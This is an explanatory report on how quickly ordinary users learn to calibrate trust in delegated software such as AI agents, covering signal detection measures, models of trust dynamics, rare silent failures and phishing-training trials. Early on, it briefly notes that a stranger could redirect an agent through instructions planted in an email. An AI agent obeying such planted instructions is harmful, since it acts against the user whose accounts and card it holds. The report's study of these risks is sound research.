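# How Quickly Ordinary Users Learn to Calibrate Trust in Delegated Software

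## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

Delegated software is software that a person lets act on their behalf. Examples range from spam filters, which decide which emails a person sees, to AI agents, which can send email, buy goods or change files as well as answer questions. Trust in such software is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the software is on the task at hand. Researchers have studied calibration since the late 1980s, at first focusing on operators of industrial and other workplace systems. Calibration now also matters for people with no technical training, some of whom have given software access to their inboxes and bank cards.

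Suppose a retired bus driver wants to visit his daughter in Lisbon. He connects an agent to his email account and his debit card and asks it to book a flight and tell her when he lands. The agent needs his credentials, meaning the passwords, login sessions, access tokens and card details that let software act as the user. To trust it to the right degree he would have to know:

- how often it books the right flight and, separately, how often it writes the right thing to the right person;
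- whether it will show him an approval prompt, a request to allow or deny an action, before it pays;
- whether a stranger could redirect it by putting instructions in an email that it reads;
- whether its maker earns a commission from some airlines;
- whether next month's version will behave like this month's;
- how he would find out about a mistake, and whether he could undo it.

In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in the journal *Human Factors*, Lee and See sort such knowledge into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The driver can observe some of the performance, such as whether the agent booked the flight he wanted. He cannot watch the process, and he can learn little about the purpose except from advertising. He will also miss some errors in performance, called silent failures, because they leave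 nothing that a user would notice in normal use. If the agent books the right flight but also forwards his bank statement to the wrong address, he will think it worked correctly.

### Trust, reliance and the match between them

Trust is a person's expectation that the software will do what they want when they cannot fully check it. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting the software's output, delegating a task to it or leaving its work unchecked, whatever they say they believe. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and they list factors that affect whether trust leads to reliance, including workload, lack of time, self-confidence and the effort of switching the automation on.

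They also divide the match between trust and capability into parts. Calibration, in their narrow sense, is how well trust matches capability overall. Trust that exceeds what the system can do is overtrust, and trust that falls short is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Someone who feels about equally comfortable with an agent that errs once in ten bookings and one that errs once in a thousand has poor resolution. Functional specificity is how far a person's trust varies between the software's functions. A user with high functional specificity might trust the agent to search for flights but doubt its handling of refunds, rather than having one feeling about the whole product. Temporal specificity is how far trust changes when an update or an unfamiliar task changes what the software can do. To be calibrated in the fuller sense of following reliability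 on the task at hand, trust needs all of these.

The usual terms for the resulting failures of behaviour come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by false alarms. They used a separate term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the people who have to work with the result.

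### Why ratings and agreement rates mislead

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people about it, but Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, show how much their answers can differ from their behaviour. In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a model since retired. They learned the correct answer after each conversation. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations. That group correctly judged that it was often wrong, and rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. Yet 61% of them adopted its answer in the fifth conversation, which was about a question each student felt unsure of. That is clearly more than the roughly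 40% the researchers estimated would have switched by chance.

Questionnaires can also predict the opposite of how people behave. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

Watching behaviour is better, but the most obvious behavioural measure, how often a person agrees with the software, doesn't show whether they agree when it is right. If an assistant is right on 90 tasks out of 100, a person who rejects only the ten wrong answers has the same 90% agreement rate as someone who rejects ten right answers and accepts every wrong one.

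*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and concludes that neither how often people agree with an AI nor how often they switch to its answer shows whether they relied on it appropriately. Many recent experiments therefore have people answer first, see the advice, and answer again. Researchers can then count how often people replace a wrong answer with correct advice, and how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong.

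Studies that measure trust calibration have not settled on a method. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 of them. Most compare people's trust ratings for a more reliable system and a less reliable one. This shows whether people rank the two correctly, but not whether they overtrust both. Others correlate trust with reliability as it changes, but people whose trust shifts too much can still score well. Eighteen papers compare how much people rely on a system with an ideal amount, but people may rely on a system to save effort rather than because they trust it.

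### Separating skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, directly addresses the problem of the two users. It applies whenever someone must sort cases into two kinds, such as fraudulent and genuine emails, or agent actions that the user would and would not want. The theory assumes that each case gives the person an impression of how suspicious it is, and that these impressions form two overlapping bell curves, with bad cases looking more suspicious on average. The person flags any case whose suspiciousness exceeds their personal threshold. Flagging a bad case is called a hit, and flagging a good one is called a false alarm.

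Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z takes a proportion and returns the point on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that has that proportion of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person tells bad cases from good ones. It is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, and a value of 0 means the person can't tell the cases apart. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point where the curves cross. A negative c means the person readily calls cases bad, whatever their skill, and a positive c means they are reluctant to.

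Suppose a person flags 80% of bad emails and 20% of good ones. After a lesson on fraud, she flags 90% of the bad ones and 35% of the good ones. For comparison, the last row of the table shows a lesson that raised her hits without raising her false alarms.

| | Bad emails flagged | Good emails flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| After the lesson | 90% | 35% | 1.67 | −0.45 |
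| After a lesson in discernment | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |

The lesson made her more suspicious but no better at telling fraudulent emails from legitimate ones. A trainer who counted only the frauds she caught would report a success, but if half the emails were fraudulent, her overall accuracy would have fallen from 80% to 77.5%.

Becoming more suspicious can still be worthwhile. In 1,000 emails of which 100 are bad, her new habits catch ten more frauds and flag 135 more genuine messages. That is worthwhile if a missed fraud does more than 13.5 times as much harm as a needless flag, as it clearly does when the fraud empties her bank account. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, concluded that phishing interventions aimed at response bias may bring more net benefit than those aimed at sensitivity. But suspicion does more harm as the share of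 legitimate cases grows, and someone who blocks a third of an agent's legitimate actions loses much of the benefit of using it.

Stanislaw and Todorov note that d′ is free of response bias only if both curves are normal and equally wide. They doubt that this assumption holds for some tasks, and a plain yes-or-no test cannot check it. Small samples also cause problems. A person who catches all five bad emails in a test has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust the counts before they can compute d′. Since most people encounter few bad cases, d′ for a single person is a rough estimate.

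Even so, the measures can reveal effects that accuracy misses. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people in Britain judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI help but received no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But the recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required before answering yes, with c 0.19 to 0.34 lower than for people working alone.

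In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed over 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When the AI's advice conflicted with their first answer, people rejected 80% of the wrong advice, the same rate as the email reader before her lesson, but also 66% of the right advice. Those pooled rates give a d′ of only about 0.43 and a c of about −0.63, which suggest weak discernment and a strong tendency to stick with first answers.

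### What the measures leave out

Some critics think calibration is the wrong target for many decisions. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibration assumes a known right answer, a stable benchmark and a fixed set of goals and options, and that researchers measure it on isolated recommendations. Their example is a hiker who takes the path that an AI correctly calls the shortest, gets caught in a storm with no shelter along the path, and is injured. Knowing whether the hiker's trust was calibrated is little help in judging whether the decision was good.

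The objection applies to some delegated tasks more than others. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, such as whether an agent paid an invoice that its user did not owe. Whether an agent planned a good holiday may have no right answer, particularly if its suggestions changed what the user wanted. The complaint about isolated recommendations is harder to dismiss. Wischnewski and colleagues distinguish cooperation, in which a person accepts or rejects each piece of advice, from delegation, in which the person must accept or reject the system as a whole. Most of the experiments concern cooperation, although the bus driver's case is one of delegation.

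Relying on a test score also assumes that there is something to detect and that the person is looking for it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as signal detection and considers whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely before it considers skill. A silent failure provides no such cues. Laboratory participants also usually know what they are being tested on. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants judged about three in four emails correctly, possibly because their instructions told them to look for phishing.

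### What "quickly" means, and for whom

Speed of learning can mean the number of encounters a person needs, the calendar time those encounters take, or how long the learning lasts. These measures can give very different results. The students whom Jones and colleagues paired with the always-wrong assistant followed it against their own view 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. That change was fast in both encounters and time, since the conversations averaged little over a minute, but nobody retested the students a month later to see whether it lasted. Someone who uses an assistant to book two trips a year would need two years for the same four encounters, and may be using different software by the end.

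An encounter also helps users calibrate their trust only if they learn the outcome. When the researchers withheld the correct answers, participants ended up following the always-wrong assistant 48% of the time and the always-right one 38% of the time.

An ordinary user here is someone without training in software or security who uses delegated software for their own affairs, with their own money and accounts at stake. Few studies observe such people in daily life. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among their 96 papers; 29 of the laboratory studies explicitly recruited students, and nearly all the online ones used paid crowdsourcing panels. Panel members may well be ordinary users, but doing a word puzzle for a small fee does not put their own money or accounts at risk.

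Much of the evidence on phishing comes from employees, who work behind filters that a security team maintains and whose employer usually bears much of the loss from a successful attack. Programmers can read an agent's log and restore an earlier version of a file. Students are young, which matters because *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* links greater susceptibility to older age and lower cognition.

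Professional experience also changes how people use automation, but it does not always make them more cautious. MITRE (2021), an American research non-profit, describes experiments by Victor Riley in which only 35% to 50% of undergraduates used an automated aid, depending on workload, and the share did not drop after the aid failed. When Riley repeated the experiments with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout its failure.

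So rates from any of these groups are poor guides to the rates among the public. Patterns of bias may carry over better than levels of skill. Benk and Miller found that age and knowledge of the task predicted sensitivity but had no effect on where people set their threshold. That was a single experiment with word puzzles, and it needs repeating with money at stake.

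## How experience changes trust, and why rare failures teach slowly

The bus driver cannot inspect how his agent works, so he will learn about it mostly from how its tasks turn out. Researchers have studied this kind of learning since the early 1990s, often by asking people to rate their trust after every trial of a task and then fitting an equation to the ratings.

### How each outcome moves trust

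*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes an influential early experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days, including ten for training. After each trial, they rated their trust on a ten-point scale. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose mildly while the pump worked and fell steeply after each fault.

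Lee and Moray fitted a time-series model to the ratings, in which trust after each trial depends on trust after the previous trial, how well the plant performed and whether a pump failed. Because part of each rating carries over into the next, a single fault lowers trust for several trials afterwards. In later work, Lee and Moray found that people used the automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and otherwise ran the pumps by hand.

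A newer model by Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, needs only two running totals, α for successes and β for failures:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed, possibly larger, amount to β. The starting values of α and β represent what the person expected before using the software. Formally, trust follows a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose mean is the ratio above and which narrows as α and β grow.

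Suppose the driver starts with no opinion, so α and β are both 1, and each success adds 1 to α. After 20 successes, his trust is 21/22, or about 95%. If a failure adds 1 to β, his first failure lowers his trust to 21/23, or about 91%. If a failure counts five times as much as a success, his trust falls to 21/27, or about 78%.

| | Failure counts the same as a success | Failure counts five times as much |
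|---|---|---|
| Before the first task | 50% | 50% |
| After 20 successes | 95% | 95% |
| After one failure | 91% | 78% |
| Successes needed to regain the earlier level | 21 | 105 |

At five tasks a day, 105 clean tasks take three weeks.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had each supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials. The drones' threat detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They trained the model on each person's first ten trust ratings, then updated it with one more rating every ten trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's model. It fitted some people badly. A few people's trust swung up and down throughout, and four people almost always reported very low trust, whatever the drones did.

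The model also assumes that the software's reliability stays constant and that the user finds out immediately whether each task succeeded. Those assumptions held for the drones, which participants supervised for about an hour, but they are much less likely to hold for an agent that someone uses for a year.

### Whether failures weigh more than successes

Yang and colleagues measured how single outcomes change trust. They showed 75 adults (average age 23) a long series of pictures, then tested which ones they recognised. In each of 40 trials, a participant chose between two pictures, saw an automated aid's recommendation and chose again. The participant then learned whether the final choice was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by an average of 3.7 to 5.0 points, depending on the circumstances,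 and a right one raised it by 1.2 to 1.9.

Trust falls further after a failure than it rises after a success, but much of this gap could be arithmetic rather than overreaction. Someone who trusts an aid at 75% and weighs all outcomes equally will lose three times as much trust after a failure as they gain after a success, because the failure is more surprising. When Yang and colleagues compared trials that differed only in whether the aid was right, trust fell 2.6 and 3.1 times as much as it rose. If the trust ratings are read as estimates of reliability, those ratios are roughly what we would expect from someone who weighs all outcomes equally.

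The drone data are better evidence because the Beta model already accounts for surprise. When Guo and Yang fitted the model to each person separately, failures still generally carried more weight than successes. The size of the difference is uncertain. The factor of five in the table above is only an illustration, as is the 2.5 that Guo and Yang use.

In the Beta model, counting failures more heavily than successes permanently lowers trust in mediocre software. For software that is right 90% of the time, trust eventually settles at 78% if failures count 2.5 times as much as successes, and at 64% if they count five times as much. More experience does not raise it to 90%. But for software that fails once in 1,000 tasks, trust settles at 99.5% even with the fivefold weight, so overreacting to failures does little to protect users from rare ones.

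Trust also depended on things other than the aid's reliability. When participants gave up a right answer on the aid's advice, their trust fell by 5.0 points. When they kept their right answer, it fell by only 3.7, although the aid had made the same mistake. Good advice raised trust by 1.9 points among participants who had first answered wrongly, but by only 1.2 among those who had been right all along. By the same logic, the driver might lose little trust in an agent that booked the wrong date if the ticket turned out to be refundable, and so learn less from the near miss than he could have.

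### Early encounters and recent ones

In the Beta model, the first few encounters change trust the most. The driver's first success raises his trust from 50% to 67%, while his 21st adds only 0.2 percentage points. Guo and Yang saw this pattern in most of their participants, whose trust varied at the start and then stabilised.

The model ignores the order of events. Twenty successes and one failure produce the same trust whether the failure came first or last, so the model does not imply that first impressions decide what people believe later. Order does affect people's trust, however, and in at least one set of experiments they gave more weight to recent events.

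Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues, using data from 240 undergraduates. The students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship they saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the adviser would get the next one right. In most conditions the adviser's reliability changed without warning, and in two of them it switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships. The students' estimates moved towards the true reliability but never fully caught up with it. The most recent outcomes had a large effect on the estimates.

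One of the learning rules that Strickland and colleagues consider, the delta rule, builds in this preference for recent events:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and k sets the speed of learning. If k is 0.1, a failure lowers an estimate of 95% to 85.5%, and ten successes bring it back to 94.9%. After 50 more tasks, the failure has about half a percent of its original effect. At five tasks a day, someone who learned this way would have almost forgotten a failure after ten days.

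Early encounters may matter most because they affect whether people keep using an agent. If failures count five times as much as successes and the agent fails on its third task, the driver's trust drops to 33%. He may well disconnect it, and then he'll see no more evidence. People who give up on a good agent never learn that they misjudged it, while people who trust an agent too much keep using it and may eventually find out. The experiments with pictures and ships could not show this effect because participants saw the automation's answers whether or not they accepted them.

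### One assistant, several kinds of task

People use an AI agent, unlike a ship classifier, for many unrelated tasks. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people learn how reliable an AI is at each task separately. In the study, 240 American adults, with an average age of 42, did ten trials each of finding grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and varied the order of the tasks. In each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

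People carried their beliefs from one task to the next. For every ten points higher someone's final estimate was on one task, their first estimate on the next was three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues count this as an error because a rational user would start afresh with an unrelated task. That standard seems too strict, since a system that is good at one thing may well be good at another, and participants couldn't know that the researchers had set the three levels independently. Still, the carry-over shows how users can extend trust from one of the software's functions to another without evidence, for example by trusting an agent with a bank card because it writes excellent emails.

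Within each task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction, but their steps were about half as large as they should have been. To calculate the correct steps, the researchers first asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong, which showed how firmly they held their starting belief. They then applied Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Updating at half speed would take the driver from 50% to about 73% after 20 good outcomes, instead of 95%. The one-half estimate pools successes and failures, so it is consistent with the finding that failures weigh more.

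People's beliefs about the AI had a modest effect on how much they relied on it. For each ten-point rise in a person's estimate, the odds that they would let the AI answer rose by a little under a fifth. People who felt more confident in their own ability delegated less than others who held the same belief about the AI.

The design has two main limits. Each level of accuracy always went with the same task, so reactions to a poor assistant are hard to separate from reactions to grammar questions. Participants also received the correct answer after every trial. Biswas and colleagues needed this feedback to measure learning, but users of an agent often do not get it.

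### Experience without answers

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults 15 predictions from an AI that judges whether a mark on the skin is a melanoma, without telling them which predictions were correct. Each prediction came with scores for the likelihood of cancer and the prediction's dependability, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates.

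Participants first went through one of five introductions. One gave no examples, and three gave examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or both. The fifth gave both and also disclosed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a great deal.

Showing confident rather than unconfident examples made no difference to trust. Participants who learned about the limitation sometimes rated individual cases differently from those who saw no examples, but their scores on a general trust questionnaire did not differ reliably after the researchers adjusted for prior attitudes. The introductions explained only about 3% of the variation in how closely case ratings matched the AI's performance.

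Ventura and colleagues also did not find that calibration improved over the 15 cases. This is weak evidence that people cannot learn from such cases, because the study's statistical models of calibration over time did not give reliable results. We would also expect little improvement if nobody tells people when the software is wrong. Jones and colleagues saw much the same when they withheld the correct answers from their students.

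Ventura and colleagues place more weight on another result. The set of 15 cases a participant happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, which they take as a sign that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. But the set could affect calibration even if people noticed no differences. Someone who rated every case at 70% would look well calibrated on a set where the AI was right 70% of the time, and badly calibrated on any other. Consistent with this, the set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

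Months of use may not help either. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Each time, participants also attempted the same kinds of math problem. The hardest kind asked them to find the most profitable plan within a set of constraints.

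| Hardest problem | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought their solution was correct | 64% | 81% | 94% |
| Solved it correctly | 50% | 47% | 48% |

Confidence rose by 30 percentage points while accuracy stayed flat. The study is too small to support strong conclusions, though. Participants joined and left between surveys, there was no comparison group, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. They meant the confidence question for people who had used ChatGPT on the problem, while the accuracy figures cover everyone who answered. The paper also gives two conflicting figures for accuracy in the third survey, 11 correct out of 23 and 13%. Hümmer and colleagues do show that confidence can grow with familiarity in a group whose results are not improving.

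### How long a rare failure takes to appear

The aids in the experiments described so far were wrong in at least one case in 20, and usually far more, which is often enough for people to react. Few people would give their bank card to an agent that failed that often. Trust is harder to calibrate when an agent nearly always works.

A clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If software fails at a rate p, and failures are independent, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is the highest rate that the record leaves plausible. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, this bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

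After 20 clean tasks, the driver's trust in the agent reaches 95% under the Beta model, but the agent could still be failing in as many as one task in seven. After 500 clean tasks, it could still be failing in up to 0.6% of tasks, or about one in 170. The driver would need 3,000 tasks without a failure to show that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks.

Suppose the agent fails once in 1,000 tasks on average and the driver gives it five tasks a day. He will wait an average of 200 days for his first failure. About 61% of users like him will see none in the first 100 days, and it takes about 600 days to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If users notice only one failure in five, it takes about eight years to have a 95% chance of noticing one.

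| Failures the user would notice | Average wait for the first | Users who notice none in 100 days | Time for a 95% chance of noticing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 10 | 2 days | almost none | 6 days |
| 1 task in 100 | 20 days | under 1% | 60 days |
| 1 task in 1,000 | 200 days | 61% | 600 days |
| 1 task in 5,000 (a failure in 1,000 tasks, one in five noticed) | 2.7 years | 90% | 8.2 years |

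One failure in five is an assumption, but the true share will be below 100% for any agent that can fail silently.

Luck also makes a large difference. After 200 days, 37% of these users will have had no failures, 37% will have had one and 26% will have had two or more. They can reach quite different opinions of the same agent, even though each has given it 1,000 tasks. But 1,000 such users together experience about five failures a day, so anyone who could see all their records could estimate the failure rate within weeks.

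The table assumes that failures occur at random, but real ones may cluster in certain tasks, such as refunds or bookings for people with unusual names. A user who rarely gives the agent those tasks will go longer before seeing a failure, and may then see several close together.

### Rare events count for too little

A user who hasn't experienced a failure may still know that one is possible. But people who learn about risks from experience tend to give rare events too little weight when they make choices.

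Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) demonstrated this in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. They offered students choices such as losing 3 points for certain or taking a one-in-ten chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Among students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss. Others had to learn the odds by pressing two buttons and watching the outcomes, as often as they liked, before making a choice that counted. Only 28% of them chose the certain loss.

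One reason is that people sampled little, typically about 15 times across both buttons. Someone who tries the gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Another is that recent draws influenced choices more than earlier ones, much as in the experiments with ships. A rare event is usually absent from recent draws.

This matters most when ordinary successes bring small gains and a failure is very costly. Suppose each task saves the driver a dollar's worth of effort, and the one failure in 1,000 tasks costs him $3,000. On average he gains $1 and loses $3 per task, so he would be better off without the agent. But there is a 61% chance that after 100 days he will have gained $500 and lost nothing, and that experience would give him good reason to hand over more.

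The laboratory result is a limited guide to agents because the stakes were small and the students had no information beyond what they sampled. A user who has read about an agent emptying someone's account may well be influenced more by that story than by personal experience at first. With five uneventful tasks a day, however, the user soon has many more personal experiences to draw on than stories.

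### Rare failures are also harder to spot

The calculations above treat the share of failures that users notice as fixed, but it probably falls as failures become rarer. People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things rarely appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

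Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found the same effect with email in *Hacking the Human*. According to the review *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, they asked three groups to tell malicious messages from legitimate ones. Malicious messages made up 20% of one group's emails, 5% of another's and 1% of the third's. Attacks were most likely to succeed in the group that received the fewest. Sawyer and Hancock point out that a better filter therefore makes each attack that gets past it more dangerous.

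Signal detection theory shows why this need not be due to carelessness or lack of skill. The email reader from the previous section had a sensitivity (d′) of 1.68 before her lesson. If half her emails are bad, she is most accurate with her threshold for calling an email bad set midway between the typical good email and the typical bad one, and she catches 80% of the bad ones. As bad emails become rarer, most of the slightly suspicious ones are genuine, so she has to raise her threshold to stay as accurate as possible. At Sawyer and Hancock's three rates, she would catch 51%, 18% and 3% of the bad emails, although her ability to tell good emails from bad has not changed.

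Real people do not adjust nearly that far, as the search for tools shows, and they shouldn't if a missed fraud does much more harm than a false alarm. But checking a reliable agent's work pushes anyone in the same direction. Nearly every time the driver investigates something odd, he will find nothing wrong, and he'll learn to investigate less. This adds to automation complacency, the tendency to check too little when an automated system usually works.

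Making the agent more reliable lengthens the wait further. If it failed once in 10,000 tasks and users still noticed one failure in five, a user would need about 82 years to have a 95% chance of noticing a failure. The agent would do a tenth as much harm on the same tasks, so users would be better off as long as they didn't respond by giving it tasks where a failure would do much more harm.

### When experience teaches quickly

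People can learn quickly under the right conditions. Participants in Yang and colleagues' laboratory study completed the 40 picture trials in about nine minutes. By the end, average trust was 57 out of 100 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. These ratings were in the correct order, though all were a little low compared with the aids' accuracy. Trust varied widely between participants, particularly with the least accurate aid, so some still misjudged how reliable an aid was at the end.

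In that experiment, failures were frequent, participants could see them, and they found out within seconds. The same was true in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, where students quickly grew warier of an assistant that was always wrong. Some everyday failures of delegated software are almost as easy to learn from. Guo and Yang give the example of a household robot that reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment without detecting that the doctor has rescheduled it. The person arrives at the surgery, discovers the mistake and knows what caused it. An agent that made such mistakes in one task out of ten would lose its user's confidence within a week or two.

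Learning slows when any of these conditions is missing. The driver might book too few trips to notice even a high failure rate. He might never look at the messages the agent sends on his behalf. Or the consequences might arrive too late for him to connect them with their cause. If the agent enters his card details on a fraudulent site in March and the thieves first use them in September, he will have seen six months of apparently good service, and he may blame the last shop where he paid by card.

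## What phishing training teaches and how long it lasts

People learn slowly from failures that rarely happen, but an employer can speed up the learning by staging failures. In phishing, a criminal pretends to be someone trustworthy, such as a bank or an IT department, and sends a message to get the recipient to enter a password, open an infected file or follow a harmful link. Many organisations send their staff simulated phishing emails and give a short lesson to anyone who falls for one.

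Judging phishing emails takes much the same skill as supervising delegated software. In both cases, someone with other things to do has to spot a rare bad case among many ordinary ones, often with their credentials at stake. Researchers have also used phishing training to run some very large experiments on how people without technical training learn this skill.

### How the training is supposed to work

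Annual training is an online course, usually a mix of videos and quizzes, that employees must take once a year. Embedded training is a lesson shown only to employees who fall for a simulated phishing email, at the moment they do. The employee clicks a link, and in some programmes types in a password, then lands on a page explaining that the email was a test. The page typically points out the warning signs they missed and asks them to report suspicious messages in future.

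Kumaraguru and colleagues proposed embedded training in 2007. They reasoned from research on learning that people would learn best if they made a real decision about an email and then got immediate feedback. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports in its literature review that early laboratory studies supported this idea. Volunteers in role-playing exercises got better at identifying phishing, remembered what they had learned for at least several days, and learned more when training was repeated.

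Kumaraguru and colleagues (2008) and Hillman and colleagues (2023) also found that employees in real workplaces failed fewer tests over time. But neither study had a true control group, so the later emails may have been easier to recognise. Laboratory volunteers also gave the lessons far more attention than most employees do, spending 15 minutes on the training in one early study.

### A trial with a control group

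Ho and colleagues analysed a trial that dealt with both problems. It included 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian healthcare organisation, who each received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The organisation randomly divided them into five groups of about 3,950. People in the control group who clicked the link saw an ordinary error page, while those who clicked in the other four groups saw a lesson. The lesson was either a static page or an interactive series of questions, and it either gave generic advice or discussed the email they had just fallen for.

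People in the training groups clicked slightly less than those in the control group. Their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower after adjustment for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures. Averaged across the ten emails used, the difference was 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email affected clicking much more than the training did, as these six examples show.

| Subject of the simulated email | Control group who clicked | Training groups who clicked (average of four) |
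|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked on a simulated phishing email. By the eighth month, 56% had clicked on at least one, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven. Avoiding a few of these emails is therefore weak evidence that someone will avoid the next one.

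The average understates the lessons' effect on employees who saw them. Until employees in the training groups clicked, they received exactly the same thing as the control group, so the whole difference must come from those who had already seen a lesson. At most 56% of employees had seen one by the end, which implies a reduction of at least three percentage points among them. That is still small compared with the gap between an email that 2% of people fell for and one that 31% did.

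The lessons could hardly have done more, because few people read them. The roughly 15,800 people in the training groups received 15,332 lessons over eight months, about one each. Over half of the visits to the lesson page ended within ten seconds, and between 37% and 51%, depending on the format, lasted no measurable time, though some browsers may have blocked the timer. Employees completed 24% of the lessons. They were no less likely to complete a repeat lesson than their first, so fatigue does not seem to explain the low completion rate.

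People who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than people who received interactive lessons but never finished one. For someone with a 15% chance of clicking, that would mean a chance of about 12.5%. But employees chose whether to finish, and those who work through questions about phishing may be more careful to begin with.

Ho and colleagues respond that careful people should also have finished the static lessons, yet those who did were no less likely to fail later. This only partly answers the objection. The two formats may have picked out different people, because finishing a static page took one click and finishing an interactive lesson meant answering every question. A trial could settle the matter by requiring randomly chosen employees to finish.

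The organisation's annual course showed no visible benefit. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked on phishing links about as often as those who were overdue to retake it. The course probably either changed behaviour very little or lost its effect within weeks. A benefit that lasted undiminished for a year could also explain this result, and the possibility couldn't be tested because everyone had to take the course, which left no untrained group for comparison.

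### Training that made people click more

An earlier trial found that embedded training did harm. Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied 14,733 employees of a large company with businesses ranging from logistics to finance. Over 15 months, the company sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails. If employees in a randomly chosen half did something dangerous, such as submitting a password, they saw a training page that they did not have to read.

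The half with training clicked 3,593 times, 16% more than the 3,087 clicks by the half without. The trained half also took 27% more dangerous actions. One possible reason is that the page reassured people. Among survey respondents who remembered it, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% that the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited to the survey completed it, and their answers cannot show that feeling safe caused anyone to click.

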